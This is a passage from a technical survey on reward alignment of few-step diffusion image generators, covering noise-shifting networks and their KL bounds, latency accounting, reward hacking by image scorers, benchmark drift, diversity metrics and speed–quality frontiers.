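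In general, the approximation needs f to vary slowly. If two noise vectors are a distance D apart, their shifts may differ by at most L·D for some constant L below 1. This Lipschitz condition guarantees that the shift is invertible and limits the error from the dropped terms to d(−log(1 − L) − L), or roughly dL²/2.

The shift f(ε) = −ε, which has L = 1, sends every noise vector to zero, so the student generates the same image every time. The true KL divergence is then infinite, but the penalty averages only 0.5 per entry.

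Even a small L may not be enough, because the bound grows with the number of noise entries, d. SD-Turbo has 16,384 entries, so stretching the noise by 10%, with f(ε) = 0.1ε, gives a penalty (half the squared shift) of 82, while the true KL divergence is 159. Eyring and colleagues do not enforce L < 1. They start f at zero and expect the penalty to keep it small. The penalty is therefore a sensible way of limiting the shift, but not a reliable estimate of the KL divergence.

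### Why a limit on the noise also limits the images

What matters in the end is how far the images have moved from the student's original distribution. The data-processing inequality guarantees that passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Since the noise determines the image, the divergence between the noise distributions splits into two parts:

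KL(noise) = KL(images) + E[ KL(noise, given the image) ]

The last term is never negative, so the divergence between the outputs can't exceed the divergence between the noise distributions. With g(x) = 2x, every output comes from exactly one noise value, and both divergences are 0.5. The one-pixel student sends positive noise to white and negative noise to black, so shifting its noise by 1 raises the share of white pixels from 50% to 84%. The divergence between its outputs is only 0.26, because many noise values give the same pixel.

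Freezing the student also avoids the infinite KL divergence that appeared earlier when tuning changed a white pixel from 1 to 0.99, because a frozen student produces only 1 and −1, whatever noise it receives. But the guarantee uses the true divergence in the noise. If half the squared shift underestimates that divergence, it also underestimates the limit on the divergence in the images.

### How much of the search the network recovers

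The noise network is the student itself with LoRA adapters, which saves memory because both roles share one set of frozen weights. In its last layer, only the adapter contributes, so the shift is exactly zero at the start. Eyring and colleagues trained the adapters on about 70,000 prompts with ReNO's four rewards and no images. (Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint directly with LoRA on the same rewards lowered its GenEval score.)

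These are the GenEval scores, with the time per image. Best-of-N uses 50 candidates here, and ReNO uses 50 updates.

| Student | Alone | Noise network | Best-of-N | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo, one step | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint, one step | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell, four steps | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | not given | 0.76 (40 s) |

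The noise network achieves about half of ReNO's gain and takes 1–2% as long. GenEval is a fair test because it was not a reward and none of its prompts were in the training set, although many training prompts also describe combinations of objects and attributes. The FLUX-schnell result is the least certain, because the same student scored 0.64 in the ReNO paper and that difference is as large as the gain from the noise network. Eyring and colleagues attribute the difference to the number format used in the computation.

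With SANA-Sprint, images for the same prompt became a little more alike, as their average similarity in DINOv2 features rose from 0.780 to 0.825. ReNO had the opposite effect on SD-Turbo, lowering a similar measure from 0.770 to 0.712. This difference may arise because ReNO searches separately for each noise vector and each search can end anywhere, whereas a single network may learn to push many vectors the same way.

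### What the extra evaluation would have bought

The noise network runs once before the student, so the inference path changes slightly. A one-step student goes from one network evaluation to two, and a four-step student from four to five. SANA-Sprint's inference time rises by half instead of doubling because the text encoder and decoder still run only once.

The right comparison is therefore with a student that spends the extra evaluation on another sampling step. SANA-Sprint can run with different numbers of steps, so its GenEval scores allow this check:

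| Steps | Plain student | Total evaluations with the noise network | With the noise network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 9 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 33 | 0.72 |

With two evaluations each, the noise network scores 0.75 and the plain student 0.72, so the gain is 0.03 rather than 0.05. The advantage is still real, because the plain student doesn't reach 0.75 at any number of steps tested. Although the noise network was trained only with one-step generation, it also helps with longer sampling, but the benefit has almost disappeared at 32 steps.

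The noise network helps less on other benchmarks. Scores on DPG-Bench are nearly equal, at 79.20 with the network and 79.07 without it. Eyring and colleagues point out that their reward models process fewer than 77 tokens of a prompt, so they can't reward the details in DPG-Bench's long descriptions. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether attributes end up on the right objects, the noise network leads the two-step student by 0.02 for colour and 0.03 for shape, and ties with it for texture.

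### Noise networks for rewards without a gradient

Training the noise network requires backpropagating the reward's gradient through the student, so the reward can't come from a spelling checker or an object detector. Two later methods need only the reward's scores.

In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) train a small flow model that turns Gaussian noise into tilted noise. The student generates an image from each tilted noise sample, and the image's advantage weights an ordinary denoising loss on that sample. Training a few-step student with this kind of loss blurs its images, but here the loss trains only the noise model. On SD-Turbo, with the aesthetic score as the reward, best-of-32 raised the score from 6.09 to 6.57 but took 2.51 seconds per image instead of 0.06. ReNO reached 6.52 in 2.42 seconds. Shin and colleagues report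 that their noise model achieves comparable rewards with 16 to 205 times less computation than the search methods.

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, also remove the need for a Lipschitz condition. Their method, LeNO, adds a learned shift m(ε) and some fresh noise of width σ, then rescales the vector to its original length. Without the learned shift, this procedure leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, because random directions stay random and the lengths are preserved. The data-processing inequality then gives

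KL( q ‖ p_noise ) ≤ E[ ‖m(ε)‖² ] / (2σ²)

This is a true upper bound, whereas half the squared shift can be too low, but it may be very loose. With σ = 0.1, it is 100 times as large as half the squared shift. During training, LeNO draws several corrections for the same starting noise, scores the resulting images and makes the better corrections more likely, as GRPO does. In a toy problem with two conditions, LeNO's single correction reached rewards of 0.84 and 0.86, while a separate search that ran the generator 960 times per sample reached 0.90 and 0.83.

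### What a frozen generator cannot be made to produce

Changing the starting noise only changes how often a student produces the images it can already make. Like the other methods anchored to the student, it therefore cannot restore compositions that distillation removed, and a search over noise may miss compositions that have become rare.

Results on GenEval's test of object positions are consistent with this limit. SD-Turbo places objects correctly for only 7% of these prompts. Best-of-50 raises this to 10%, ReNO to 11% and the noise network to 14%. ReNO helps more on prompts that simply ask for two objects, where it raises SD-Turbo's success rate from an already higher 51% to 84%. On positions, ReNO raises SANA-Sprint from 41% to 60%. TDM-R1, which changes the weights, raised a four-step student from 23% to 93%.

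That contrast exaggerates the limit, since TDM-R1 trained on GenEval itself. The frozen students relied on preference models and CLIPScore, which may not penalise an image for putting a dog on the wrong side of a chair. In the ReNO paper, Eyring and colleagues found that students of very different sizes and designs reached similar scores after optimisation. They suspect this is partly because the reward models judge composition poorly, so a better reward might improve the results from the same frozen student.

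Producing images outside the student's range requires changing how the student turns noise into images. *Inference-Time Diffusion Model Distillation* (Park, Lee and Ye, 2024) keeps the student's weights but blends its early predictions with the teacher's. This can restore something the student has lost, but the teacher has to stay in memory and run at least once per image. *HyperAlign* (2026) instead uses a network that predicts LoRA weights for the generator. Its reported results on SD-Turbo and FLUX-schnell match or beat those of the noise network. The data-processing bound assumes a fixed generator, so it no longer limits how far the images can move with either method.

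## Measuring speed and quality together

A developer who claims that a four-step student matches a slow model has to measure the speed and quality of both. Either measurement can mislead, because a count of network evaluations leaves out part of the waiting time and a reward model can give a high score to an image of a person with an extra arm.

### What the speed measures leave out

The number of steps doesn't account for guidance, which doubles the network evaluations in each step. Counting evaluations corrects this but doesn't account for differences in network size. One evaluation of FLUX-schnell, with 12 billion parameters, takes far more computation than one of SANA-Sprint, with 0.6 billion. Evaluation counts work best for comparing versions of the same model, because they don't depend on the hardware.

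Users notice the seconds each image takes. This measure includes time spent in the text encoder and the decoder, but it changes with the GPU, resolution, number format and batch size. Throughput, the number of images a server produces per second, determines what a service pays per image. A large batch raises throughput by keeping the GPU busy, but every user in the batch waits until the whole batch is finished.

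Guidance affects latency and throughput differently. Software often batches the two predictions that guidance needs. On a GPU with spare capacity, the batch takes less than twice as long as a single prediction, but on a fully loaded server it roughly halves throughput.

Distillation barely reduces memory use. The weights of a 12-billion-parameter model take up 24 GB at 16 bits per number, whether the model runs once or 50 times. Added modules take up more memory. In measurements by Eyring and colleagues, the noise network increases FLUX-schnell from 12 to 13 billion parameters, adding about 2 GB.

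### A latency budget

*Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* reports that few-step sampling of a batch of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium took 0.43 to 1.21 seconds on an H100 GPU. During training, the distilled student stops after one to four steps. If the two times are for one and four generator evaluations, the three extra evaluations take 0.78 seconds, so each takes roughly 0.26 seconds and the rest of the pipeline takes roughly 0.17 seconds.

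| Run | Evaluations | Generator | Everything else | Total | Share of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps with guidance | 40 | 10.40 s | 0.17 s | 10.57 s | 2% |
| 20 steps without guidance | 20 | 5.20 s | 0.17 s | 5.37 s | 3% |
| Four-step student | 4 | 1.04 s | 0.17 s | 1.21 s | 14% |
| One-step student | 1 | 0.26 s | 0.17 s | 0.43 s | 40% |

The top two rows are extrapolations, but the first matches the paper's longest many-step time, 10.57 seconds, which suggests the split is about right.

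Going from 40 evaluations to one cuts the time by a factor of only 25. A decoder that saved 0.1 seconds would speed up the 40-evaluation model by 1% and the one-step student by 23%, so the decoder and the text encoder become worth optimising after distillation.

Hardware can affect measured speed as much as the method does. In the image experiments of Lin and colleagues, each four-step sample took about 0.55 GPU-seconds at 512 × 512 pixels. The four-step student in the table took 0.08 at 1024 × 1024, although both students make exactly four evaluations and their base models are similar in size. Lin and colleagues' figure includes scoring by the reward models, and their H20 GPUs are much slower than an H100 at this kind of work.

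### Giving both models the same conditions

Two models have equal inference budgets if they take the same time on the same hardware or, when they use the same network, if they make the same number of network evaluations. A method that adds an evaluation should be compared with a student that uses the extra evaluation for another sampling step, as in the earlier comparison for the noise network.

The models should also use the same sampler, or at least samplers that suit them. The undistilled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores −4.49 on HPSv3 with four guided steps and 9.96 with 32, so a student that beats its teacher at four steps has beaten a model that doesn't work at that setting.

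Many systems use a language model to rewrite and expand the prompt before generation, a step that is easy to overlook when comparing models. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge images made with and without rewriting. For FLUX.1-dev, the share that matched the prompt rose from 73% to 95% with rewriting, a larger gain than most alignment methods achieve. If only one of two models receives rewritten prompts, the comparison mostly measures the effect of rewriting. The reported latency should also include the language model's running time.

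Training compute should be reported separately, because training happens once, and in GPU-hours, because rounds of training differ in length. Lin and colleagues ran each image trainer for 400 rounds on eight GPUs. ReFL, which uses the reward's gradient, took 24 hours, and MeanFlowNFT, which uses only the reward's scores, took 48. ReFL also reached a higher GenEval2 score, 0.465 against 0.411. On video, however, ReFL used 2,426 GPU-hours and MeanFlowNFT 1,631, partly because the ReFL run generated 50% more samples, and ReFL's reward ended slightly below where it started.

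Training with ReFL uses less computation than best-of-8 search after about 180,000 images. The training run takes 24 hours on eight GPUs, or about 194 GPU-hours, while search with the same student on the same GPUs would add seven more samples, or 3.8 GPU-seconds, per image. However, the two approaches won't give equally good images.

### An aligned many-step baseline

Papers on few-step alignment often compare an aligned student with an unaligned teacher. This mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of using fewer steps. To measure how much quality is lost by using fewer steps, researchers need to compare the student with a teacher that has had the same kind of alignment.

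TDM-R1 learns a reward for every step. Luo and colleagues emphasise that their student scores 0.92 on GenEval with four model evaluations, while its base model scores 0.63 with 80. Their results also include the same base model after alignment with Flow-GRPO and DGPO. In the table, DeQA measures technical image quality.

| Model | Evaluations | GenEval (trained on) | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
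|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 0.63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| With Flow-GRPO | 80 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| With DGPO | 80 | 0.97 | 5.31 | 4.03 | 1.08 | 22.41 | 3.60 |
| Student before TDM-R1 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.41 | 4.05 | 0.99 | 22.36 | 3.30 |
| Student with TDM-R1 | 4 | 0.92 | 5.42 | 4.07 | 1.11 | 22.39 | 3.55 |

The student easily outperforms the ordinary teacher but not the aligned teachers. Its 8% failure rate on GenEval prompts is higher than DGPO's 3%, but still good for a model that uses a twentieth of the network evaluations.

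The student beats Flow-GRPO on all five held-out scores and DGPO on three. Distillation accounts for part of this lead. Before any reward training, the student's ImageReward was 0.12 above the base model's. TDM-R1 then added 0.12, while DGPO added 0.21 to the base model's score. However, DGPO lowered the aesthetic and DeQA scores, while TDM-R1 did not. Luo and colleagues copied the Flow-GRPO and DGPO scores from earlier papers, so small differences in evaluation could also affect the comparison.

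The student compares more favourably on text rendering. Its accuracy of 0.95 is between Flow-GRPO's 0.92 and DGPO's 0.96, and it does better than both on all five held-out scores.

A comparison between a distilled student and an aligned baseline depends on how well the baseline was tuned. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a 50-step model tuned with ReFL and the four-step DMDR student have almost the same HPS, at 32.07 and 32.11. The student's PickScore is much higher, at 22.49 against 22.01. But ReFL had lowered the 50-step model's PickScore from its original 22.18, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed the gap.

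### Do tuned students gain from more steps?

Ideally, a student could take four steps for most requests and more when someone wants a better image. Lin and colleagues tested this with students tuned at four steps, using 256 prompts and the same starting noise throughout. They scored the images with HPSv3, which was held out. Like ReFL, the FewStepOPSD trainer uses the reward's gradient, but it turns that gradient into a regression target.

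| Trainer | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewStepGRPO | 11.58 | 11.15 | 10.49 | 10.09 |
| MeanFlowAWM | 12.30 | 12.36 | 12.17 | 11.85 |
| DMDAWM | 13.10 | 13.24 | 12.98 | 12.77 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 13.26 | 13.18 | 12.96 | 12.85 |
| DMDNFT | 13.49 | 13.49 | 13.34 | 13.13 |
| FewStepOPSD | 13.06 | 13.27 | 13.29 | 13.19 |
| ReFL | 13.80 | 13.50 | 13.12 | 12.87 |

Using eight times the computation lowered the score for six of the seven students. Preference training doesn't seem to be the cause, because the HPSv3 score of the student they all started from fell by 17% over the same range, more than any of theirs. That student had already adapted to four-step generation during distillation.

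Lin and colleagues found individual images that look cleaner with eight or sixteen steps, so the average scores may miss some real improvement. They also found failures. For one prompt containing text, the image at 32 steps was reduced to little more than lettering. HPSv3 fell from 12.18 to 0.32, while CLIPScore rose from 0.275 to 0.324.

By contrast, SANA-Sprint's GenEval score rises slightly between one step and four before tuning. After Eyring and colleagues tuned its weights directly on rewards, it scored 0.67 with one step and 0.62 with four, so in this case the tuning removed the benefit of extra steps. A developer offering several speeds should test each one after alignment.

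### Held-out scorers with the same blind spots

The usual sign of reward hacking is a training reward that keeps rising while held-out scores fall. HPSv3 fell this way when Lin and colleagues trained students to spell, and DPG-Bench did when DMDR's developers removed the distillation loss. It can also happen more gradually, as in Lin and colleagues' FewStepOPSD run on a sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore:

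| Round | Training reward | Aesthetic score | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.450 | 5.36 | 0.507 |
| 100 | 1.570 | 6.09 | 0.405 |
| 200 | 1.606 | 6.05 | 0.441 |
| 300 | 1.624 | 5.98 | 0.486 |
| 400 | 1.641 | 5.91 | 0.493 |

The aesthetic score is highest at round 100 and then declines, as does HPSv3. But GenEval2 is highest at round 400, and text accuracy recovers most of its early loss. When to stop training therefore depends on which metrics matter to the developer. A metric used to choose the checkpoint is no longer fully held out, so the final report needs another one that is.

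A rise in a held-out score is weaker evidence than a fall, because many scorers are built on the same model. HPSv2 and PickScore are both versions of CLIP adapted to human choices, and the aesthetic score comes from a small network that takes CLIP's features as input. An image that exploits a weakness in CLIP may therefore score too high on all three.

Scorers with different designs can also share a weakness. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which is not a few-step diffusion model, on several rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images with weaker composition. Training on an object detector produced simple scenes centred on the objects, with lower aesthetic scores. With every reward, including a combination of the two, the images contained bent objects, duplicated limbs and merged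 bodies.

They then collected 202 pairs of images in which one had such artefacts and the other did not, and counted how often each scorer preferred the clean one, with ties counting as half:

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| Object detector | 58% |
| HPS | 53% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 42% |

Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so HPS and DeQA do no better than chance, and the aesthetic score seems to be higher for the damaged image more often than not. Four of the scorers in this table are also among TDM-R1's five held-out metrics. Their stability is decent evidence that TDM-R1's images stayed attractive and on topic, but little evidence about whether they have extra fingers.

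Hong and colleagues built an artefact scorer by optimising the instructions given to a vision-language model, using about 200 example images. It scored the clean image higher 80% of the time. Adding it to HPS training raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

### When a benchmark stops agreeing with people

The judgments of GenEval's object detector have aged badly. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight models and compared them with GenEval's automatic scores. These are some of the results without prompt rewriting:

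| Model | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's object detector was trained on ordinary photographs and misjudges many images from newer models. GenEval also measures position from the boxes around objects, so a suitcase correctly drawn under a table may fail because the boxes overlap. It scores Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, although people rate Gemini slightly higher. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the judge and found that 190 of 227 images GenEval had failed did match their prompts.

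People accepted 93% of Gemini's images, but their GenEval score was only 75%. When a student trained on GenEval rises from 0.61 to 0.92, some of the gain may therefore come from learning to draw scenes that are easy for the detector to recognize, with separate objects in plain view, as well as from learning to count. RTDMD's much smaller gain on GenEval2 fits this explanation. Nobody has published human judgments of GenEval-trained students that would show how much of the gain is real.

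GenEval2 has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 parts, such as an object, a colour or a relation. Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, has a vision-language model answer one question per part and records the probability the model gives to the right answer. The version for whole prompts takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, so one missing part lowers the score more than it would with an ordinary mean. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43 and the ordinary mean is 0.63.

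Soft-TIFA scores an image that people accept above one they reject 94.5% of the time, but its absolute scores are too high. People judged 14% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images fully correct, while Soft-TIFA gave the model a score of 23%. A GenEval2 score of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the images are correct. Kamath and colleagues expect that GenEval2 may also drift, and they recommend checking it regularly against human judgments.

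### How small a difference counts

Lin and colleagues treat GenEval2 differences below about 0.03 as noise when they use 256 images. If 40% of images pass a yes-or-no test, the standard error with 256 images is similar, at √(0.4 × 0.6/256) = 0.031. With all 800 prompts it would be 0.017.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score biases that score upward. If four checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score will on average be 0.03 too high. Using the same prompts and noise for every checkpoint reduces this bias, as does averaging over several images per prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that changing the random seed moves a benchmark score by about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Using four images per prompt halves both shifts.

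None of this covers variation between training runs, and most papers report only one run per method. Lin and colleagues ran two trainers with and without a correction that cancels out of the loss, effectively repeating each run. The two ReFL runs ended with nearly the same training reward, 1.617 and 1.623, but their text accuracies were 0.468 and 0.546. A held-out difference of 0.05 between two methods could therefore easily be due to chance.

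An overall score can also hide a large change in one skill. In Lin and colleagues' video experiments, DMDNFT raised the training reward most but came last on VBench. It trailed the leader, MeanFlowAWM, by only 0.32 points overall, but by 5.6 points on the amount of movement. Movement has half the weight of the other quality scores in VBench, and quality makes up 80% of the total, so a 5.6-point drop in movement lowers the total by only 0.34 points. DMDNFT also scored best on smoothness and flicker, which is easier when less is moving, and the "motion quality" part of its training reward increased.

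### Measuring variety

All the scores described so far rate one image at a time, so a student model that generates nearly the same excellent image for each prompt would score well on all of them. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this preference mode collapse and proposes a separate benchmark for it.

Measuring variety requires several images for the same prompt. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) uses 100 prompts with ten starting noises each. The simplest metrics compute the average distance between pairs of images. LPIPS compares feature maps position by position, so it is sensitive to layout and texture. Distances between DINOv2 features depend more on content, and DreamSim was trained on human judgments of similarity.

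The Vendi score turns the similarities into an effective number of different images. Following the definition in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026), put the similarities between n images in a matrix, divide it by n and find its eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1. Then

Vendi = exp( −Σ λ_i log λ_i )

Identical images score 1, and n images with nothing in common score n. Eight images whose pairwise similarities are all 0.8 count as 2.2 different images, and at a similarity of 0.9 they count as 1.6.

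A broken generator can score well on all of these diversity measures, because garbled images differ from each other. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) warns that diversity can appear to improve while the images get worse. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) recommends reading its four diversity scores together with quality and prompt adherence.

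The DMDR results on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium allow such a reading. HPS was a training reward for DMDR.

| Model | HPS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, many steps | 28.40 | 0.684 |
| Base model with ReFL, many steps | 32.07 | 0.560 |
| DMD student | 28.02 | 0.566 |
| DMDR, reward weight 0.1 | 30.40 | 0.560 |
| DMDR, reward weight 0.5 | 32.11 | 0.555 |
| DMDR, reward weight 1 | 32.48 | 0.527 |

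Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 gains 1.7 points of HPS and loses very little variety. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 gains another 0.4 points but loses five times as much variety. Here too, the aligned many-step model is the useful baseline. The default DMDR student is much less varied than the untuned teacher, but aligning the teacher to the same HPS reduces its variety by nearly as much.

### Asking people

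Human votes are the most direct check, but with only 100 votes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Distinguishing a 56% win rate from an even split takes about 270 independent votes, while a 63% win rate takes fewer than 60. Votes on the same pair of images are not independent, so adding prompts helps more than adding voters.

The question put to raters also matters. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether an image matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that an ugly but correct image didn't count as wrong. Three people judged each image, and they agreed unanimously 85% of the time. A study that shows one image per model can't detect lost variety, because people would have to compare sets of images for the same prompt to notice it.

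### Drawing the frontier

A speed–quality chart plots each model or setting as a point, with seconds per image on one axis and a held-out score on the other. A point is on the frontier if no other point beats it on one measure and at least matches it on the other. The points below come from timings by Eyring and colleagues. GenEval was not a training reward for the methods they tested, so it counts as held out.

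| Model and method | Seconds per image | GenEval | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, one step | 0.2 | 0.70 | yes |
| SANA-Sprint with noise network | 0.3 | 0.75 | yes |
| FLUX-schnell, four steps | 0.7 | 0.68 | no |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 4.4 | 0.70 | no |
| SDXL with DPO | 6.9 | 0.59 | no |
| SANA-Sprint, best of 50 | 15 | 0.79 | yes |
| FLUX-dev | 23 | 0.68 | no |
| SANA-Sprint with ReNO | 30 | 0.81 | yes |

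All four frontier points use the same small student. Increasing generation time from 0.3 to 15 seconds raises the quality score by 0.04, which is about the smallest difference detectable with a few hundred images. A logarithmic time axis spreads out the fast models, and error bars show which quality differences exceed the measurement error.

Eyring and colleagues give no timing for any SANA-Sprint setting between 0.3 and 15 seconds, so joining those two frontier points with a straight line would be wrong. SANA-Sprint with four steps and the noise network scores 0.77 and probably takes well under a second. Evaluations should therefore plot each model as a curve over several step counts and each search method as a curve over several budgets.

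The frontier also depends on which score is used. FLUX-schnell does worse here than a model a twentieth of its size, but GenEval doesn't test fine detail or lettering. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluating image generators, plots frontiers over prompt consistency, diversity and realism together, which would show if a student had raised its score by producing less varied images.

All the slow models in the table except SDXL with DPO are unaligned, so slow models look weaker than they could be. If versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were plotted by score and number of evaluations instead of seconds, the frontier would include both TDM-R1, which scores 0.92 with 4 evaluations, and DGPO, which scores 0.97 with 80. The unaligned base model, which scores 0.63 with 80 evaluations, would be far below the frontier.
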